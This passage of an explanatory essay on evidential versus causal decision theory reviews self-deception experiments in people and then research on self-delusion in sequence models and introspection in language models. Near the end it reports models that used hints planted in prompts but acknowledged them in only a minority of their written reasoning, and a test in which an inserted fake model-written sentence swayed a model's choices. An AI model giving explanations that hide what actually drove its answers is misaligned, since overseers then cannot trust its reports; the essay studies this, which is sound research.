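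The students who admitted trying were like Price's chocolate lover, Coco, who cannot take comfort from abstaining once he knows that he abstained for the comfort. Knowing why they had held on seems to have kept them from taking their endurance as good news, which supports the defender's view of humans. But that knowledge either came too late to prevent the attempt or failed to prevent it, so it did not make these students choose as CDT recommends.

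The denials are harder to interpret. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many students believed they had not tried while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1998) replies in *Real Self-Deception* that the results can be explained without the second belief. A student who wants a healthy heart, and thinks that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, can be moved to hold on without believing at any level that they are trying to. Mele grants for the sake of argument that most of the denials were sincere, but a student who knew they had cheated on a medical test might also deny it to hide the fact from the experimenter.

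*Effort denial in self-deception* reports an experiment with the same logic that asked about effort. Women changed how much pain they tolerated to produce good news about the future quality of their skin, but rated their own effort as if they had done the opposite. If they simply did not know what they had done, their ratings would not obviously lean the wrong way. The paper proposes that people partly believe they chose an act freely and partly believe something outside their control produced it, and that they shift the balance to suit themselves. Again, ratings given to an experimenter cannot show how much of this the women privately believed.

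Quattrone and Tversky also asked 315 undergraduates about voting in an imaginary election. Some read a theory that the outcome would depend on whether voters like them turned out, so they could see their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people were voting too. The others read a theory under which their own vote would not be a sign of the result. More of the first group said they would vote, although one vote had the same causal effect under both theories.

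This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma with a twin than to the smoking lesion, and someone who favours cooperating with a twin could defend these students' answers. Few people would defend straining to have a healthier heart. Both results describe behaviour, so neither can settle what people should do.

### A model of acting for the news

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the cold-water result with a model that they call self-signalling. It applies when a person cares about some trait of theirs, cannot observe it by introspection, and can learn about it from what they do. If θ stands for the trait and θ° for its actual value, the person chooses the act x that maximises

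V(x) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) · P(θ | x).

The first term is the ordinary utility of the act, such as the discomfort of the water. In the second, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to learn that one's trait is θ, and λ is the weight given to such feelings. The person thus resembles one of Demski's smoke-loving robots, in which the part that estimated probabilities had no access to the utility function the robot acted on.

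The second term does not show that people follow EDT, even though it looks just like EDT. Holding an arm in the water causes the relief, though it does not cause the healthy heart, so an agent following CDT that valued relief for its own sake could do it too. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to know whether people were seeking a healthy heart or only the feeling of having one.

The model allows for different degrees of self-knowledge. A person who takes their act at face value ignores the wish for good news and believes the signal completely. A person who knows about that wish discounts the signal, but may still be unable to stop sending it. If everyone with a healthy heart and 90 per cent of people with an unhealthy one hold on, holding on raises the chance of a healthy heart only from 50 to 53 per cent. But letting go proves that the heart is unhealthy, so even a person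 who is fully aware of the motive may still have it.

To test whether incentives affect self-deception, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had 85 Princeton students classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like". Nobody who knew the characters could take part. The students later saw the same characters in a different order, and this time guessed whether each one would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it. Each correct guess or classification, judged by an earlier group's answers, earned two cents. There was also a $40 prize for each of the three students with the most accurate classifications in one condition, and the most accurate guesses in the other.

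A student who had guessed "male" could make the guess look right by seeing the next character as male. This could not improve the guess, and the student risked losing money on the classification. The table shows the share of all trials in which students departed from their original classification.

| Bonus for accurate | New answer agrees with the guess | New answer contradicts the guess | Difference |
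|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

Students in the two conditions changed their answers about equally often, on 30 and 32 per cent of trials, but those whose bonus depended on their guesses more often changed their answers to match the guesses. A guess might influence what anyone sees next, which could explain why the difference is positive in both rows, but that alone would not explain why the difference more than doubles with the incentive. The students learned their scores only at the end, so until then they could gain only a higher opinion of their chances.

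### Choices as interventions

Other experiments suggest that people usually reason about their choices as CDT prescribes. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments that support the view that people decide using a causal model of their situation and treat their own choice as an intervention in it. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure of the scenario. Sloman and Hagmayer had already suggested in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006) that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model.

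As Saito and Shimazaki describe this theory in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, people who choose deliberately consider what causes what, and disregard base rates and the strength of each causal link. A smoker who reasoned this way would make the same choice whether the lesion was rare or common, and however closely it was associated with smoking. Knowing that the lesion causes both smoking and cancer would be enough for her to ignore the correlation between them.

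People who reason this way do not need to know much about themselves. A shopper who has no idea why she prefers one pair of stockings, or a smoker who cannot measure her craving, can still ignore what her act indicates about its causes. Demski suggested that CDT could help ignorant robots in the same way. So the evidence that people misjudge their motives does not by itself imply that they make EDT's mistakes.

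The cold-water students seem to be an exception. To explain this, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, hypothesize that people can intervene and yet treat the result as something they merely observed, as long as the situation is imprecise enough to leave them a choice of interpretation. They tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

Pain in cold water is imprecise in this way. Nobody can say exactly when it becomes unbearable, so a student can hold on for another ten seconds and believe the water hurt less. The choices in the philosophical cases are much more definite, since a player takes one box or two and a smoker lights the cigarette or doesn't. Someone who has just pressed a button to silence a fire alarm has no room for interpretation either, and both sides in the thread expected that person to know that the silence was not evidence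 of safety.

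## Whether artificial systems know what drives their acts

The defender said that a robot could always tell whether it had triggered the alarm. An engineer can ensure this by connecting the robot's command log to the part that estimates the chance of fire. In a system that learns from examples, though, nobody decides in advance which stored facts each calculation will use.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes how this affects language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model may contain the information that explains why it gave an answer. But if a user asks for the reason, the model produces its explanation in a separate computation after giving the answer, and that computation is not guaranteed to use the information. The model may only construct a story that fits the answer, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

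### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A learner can go wrong even with full access to a record of its acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines sequence models, such as language models, which learn from long strings of data to predict what comes next. A sequence model trained on recordings of an expert can act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next, but this can fail if the expert saw something that the recordings leave out.

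In one example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

1. Before anyone acts, the model gives each box a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize.
2. If it watches the expert open box 1, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. This is correct, because the expert knew.
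3. If the model has to choose, it predicts that an expert would be equally likely to open either box. It therefore picks one at random, say box 1.
4. It then updates on this choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1.

The last step uses Bayes' rule with the expert's habits:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The model now fully expects a prize, but half the time it will find a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, while still conditioning on everything that comes from outside. The choice of box then carries no news about the prize:

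P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 0.5.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. If it could see where the prize was before choosing, the two calculations would agree, as they do for a fire-alarm robot that has read its sensor.

The error can also persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A payout is three times as likely from the best arm, so it should triple the odds that the arm just pulled is the best one rather than any particular other arm. A pull without a payout should cut those odds to a third. But the expert is also six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six, and even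 a pull without a payout doubles them.

| Result of the model's own pull | Odds if it counts the pull as evidence | Odds if it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

So the deluded model, which counts its own pulls as evidence, grows more confident in an arm even when the arm fails to pay. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The deluded model settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, and in one run it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times for five payouts. The model that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

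A language model can make the same mistake with its own sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it twice, but it repeats the claim each time the customer asks again. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, so the assistant treats its own guess as evidence of what is on the menu.

Humans may have an advantage over artificial systems in recognizing their own actions. The brain's motor system sends copies of its commands to the sensory system, so that a person does not mistake their own movement for an outside event. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people cannot tickle themselves. A sequence model receives its past actions in the same form as the rest of its input, and nothing marks them as its own unless someone adds a label or trains the model to treat them differently.

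### Learning to discount one's own acts

More recordings do not fix self-delusion, because they all come from an expert who knew more than the model. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training, asking the expert what to do in the resulting situation, and scoring the model on how well it predicted the expert's answer. This requires an available expert, so a trainer with only old recordings cannot continue once the model departs from what the expert did. Ortega and colleagues regarded this case as an open problem in 2021.

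*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compared learners that only copied recordings with learners that also practised. In a similar five-armed task, the practising learners matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In some settings, the copying learners picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 pulls they were right only one time in five, the same as chance. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether a learner succeeded. Copying worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense because the choices of an error-prone expert are weaker evidence about the best arm.

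In simulated control tasks, the copying learners performed worse with access to their history than without it. Swamy and colleagues also cite earlier reports of driving systems that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Giving a robot a log of its own commands can therefore worsen its performance if it treats them as another agent's commands.

Later work offers other remedies. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) uses a statistical method to estimate the hidden variable. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends learning the structure of a task from recordings first, because this takes the most data, and then removing the delusion with a small amount of training on the model's own interactions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides the factors hidden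 from the learner into those the expert could see, which the learner can partly infer from the history of the task, and those the expert could not see, which add misleading correlations to the demonstrations.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models carrying out long tasks make more errors once their context contains their own earlier errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, while telling the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. This increase in errors resembles the fast-food assistant's behaviour, but the cause may be different, because a model might continue a pattern of errors without drawing any conclusion about a hidden fact.

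### When an inclination is worth knowing

In the box example, the prize's location does not influence the model's choice, so the choice is not evidence of where the prize is. When a hidden factor does influence an agent, the agent's own inclination is evidence about that factor, and an agent that ignores it loses useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) illustrate this with a dishonest casino in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*.

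The casino has two slot machines. It has discovered that two factors together determine which machine a gambler is drawn to: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers do not know this. The machines detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts so that gamblers do badly on the machine they prefer. The four situations below are equally common.

| Situation | Gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
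|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random and find that each machine pays out exactly 30 per cent of the time. Gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15 per cent of the time on either machine. A gambler who always went against their inclination would win 45 per cent of the time.

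A player who followed EDT and used the records of ordinary gamblers would expect 15 per cent from either machine. One who followed CDT and used the inspectors' experiment would expect 30 per cent from either, so neither player would have a reason to prefer one machine. But if the player first notices an inclination towards machine 1 and conditions on it, both theories recommend machine 2. The inclination works like a sensor reading because it carries information about drunkenness and blinking that the player cannot otherwise get. If the final choice depends only on this inclination and noise, the choice adds no further evidence.

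Bareinboim and colleagues simulated three learners, each over 1,000 plays, and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions. All three used versions of Thompson sampling, which tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best. Regret is the expected number of wins a learner loses by not always picking the better machine for the situation.

| Learner | Regret in the casino | Regret with other payouts |
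|---|---|---|
| Ignores its inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats its inclination as an observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also starts with the gamblers' win rates | 0.94 | 4.71 |

With the second set of payouts, machine 1 looks better in the gamblers' records and machine 2 looks better in the experiment. Going against one's inclination is still best. Most of the improvement in both cases came from giving the learner access to its own inclination. The last learner also used the gamblers' records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this learner kept a separate estimate for each pair of inclination and act. Records of people who followed their inclinations can supply starting estimates only for pairs in which the two match.

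The leaky fire-alarm robot could also use this method if heat on its processor affects which way it leans before it decides. Suppose it gets a hot reading and notices itself leaning towards silence. The chance of fire is then 4.6 per cent whatever it does next, so it expects to lose 4.6 by staying silent and 1.9 by sounding the alarm. If it instead notices itself leaning towards the alarm, the chance is 34.5 per cent, and it expects to lose 34.5 by staying silent and 7.9 by sounding the alarm. Under both EDT and CDT, it should sound the alarm whichever way it leans. EDT gave the wrong answer earlier because it compared silence at the lower chance of fire with the alarm at the higher one.

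This works only if the inclination reaches the part of the robot that chooses before the robot acts. In the simulations, a program gave the inclination to the learner. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest interrupting an agent just before it acts and treating the act it was about to perform as its inclination. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, develops this into a general theory of policies that take an agent's first intended action into account.

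### Whether language models recognise their own output

Language models provide a harder test of the defender's remark, because nobody designs them to keep track of their reasons. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models can tell what they meant to say. Lindsey showed the models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically called it an accident.

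Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal activity pattern that represents "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. So the model seems to use traces of what it was about to say, which is the kind of record the defender had in mind. But it does not use them consistently, and someone who alters them can mislead it.

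The people in the choice-blindness experiment usually accepted a photograph they had rejected, but a random word is a more obvious mismatch than a second attractive face, so the models may not be better at this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that used text that fitted its surroundings. The researchers stopped a model partway through reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that on a second look its next-best move was correct. They then made it choose. The model always switched to the next-best move if it had given its preferred move a probability below 70 per cent. Even when that probability was at least 95 per cent, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time.

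A system that could always recognise its own reasoning would have had grounds to distrust that sentence. But the sentence was worded as a report of a fresh look at the grid, and the model had to answer before it could check.

### Noticing a change inside

In the main experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, added the pattern for one of 50 words, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, so later models may do better, but Lindsey stresses that failures were still the norm.

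Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what such reports show. They repeated the test on models whose internals are open to outside researchers and added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

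These models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. That would not be enough for the leaky robot, which needs to know whether heat has reached its sensor or its processor. But Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from Lindsey's experiment, and noticing that something is unusual does not explain how Opus 4.1 named the right word. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but do not claim to have shown that models lack it.

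Other researchers ask whether a model has what philosophers call privileged access, which is knowledge about itself that an outsider could not work out. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether text was generated at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. They did no better than chance, and they judged their own text no better than other models did.

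*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared what models said about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey also describes a positive result by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour. The model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Differences in the two models' training could explain this, according to the grammar paper. Even if the first model had privileged access, it may only have worked out its answer and reported on it, which would tell it what it was going to do but not why.

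*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Whether they can report their reasons

Language models often leave out of their explanations what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a prompt, but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. When the correct answer came first in every example, the models also began to favour the first option, rather like the shoppers who favoured the right-hand stockings. A model may still have a usable record of an influence it omits, since *What Would Falsify It?* points out that an explanation can depend on a factor without mentioning it.

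Models do better when a researcher asks about specific reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character weighed five features, such as a flat's size and ceiling height. The researchers set the weights at random and never stated them, so the models could learn them only from 5,000 example choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The table shows how well the answers at each stage correlated with the weights that guided the models' choices after training on the examples.

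| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the models did not see their own choices while reporting. The extra training also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not taught them. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people on a similar task is about 0.80, so people are at least as good as the models on this measure.

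This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to testing the knowledge of desires that the tickle defence requires. But the models may have learned to describe a preference at the same time as they learned to act on it, without examining how they chose. The experiment also did not test whether they would use this knowledge when estimating a probability, as screening off requires.

A later experiment shows that a preference can control a model's choices without the model reporting it reliably. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) taught preferences of the same kind to a version of the open model Qwen3 and tested it at two points in training. At the earlier point, its choices followed the preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83,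 although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Information in such a network passes through 64 successive layers. Atkinson and colleagues measured which layers mattered most for each task in 32 pairs of models built from the two versions. In the models that reported accurately, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the others, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. They suggest that these models store the preference too late for the parts that report it to use. Like Demski's smoke-loving robots, such a model acts on a preference that another part of it cannot access.

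Builders can change this. Atkinson and colleagues found that a smaller, 40-layer model's reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers as well. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training could teach models to describe their internal signals accurately without the descriptions depending on those signals. Training that intervened on the signals corrected this.
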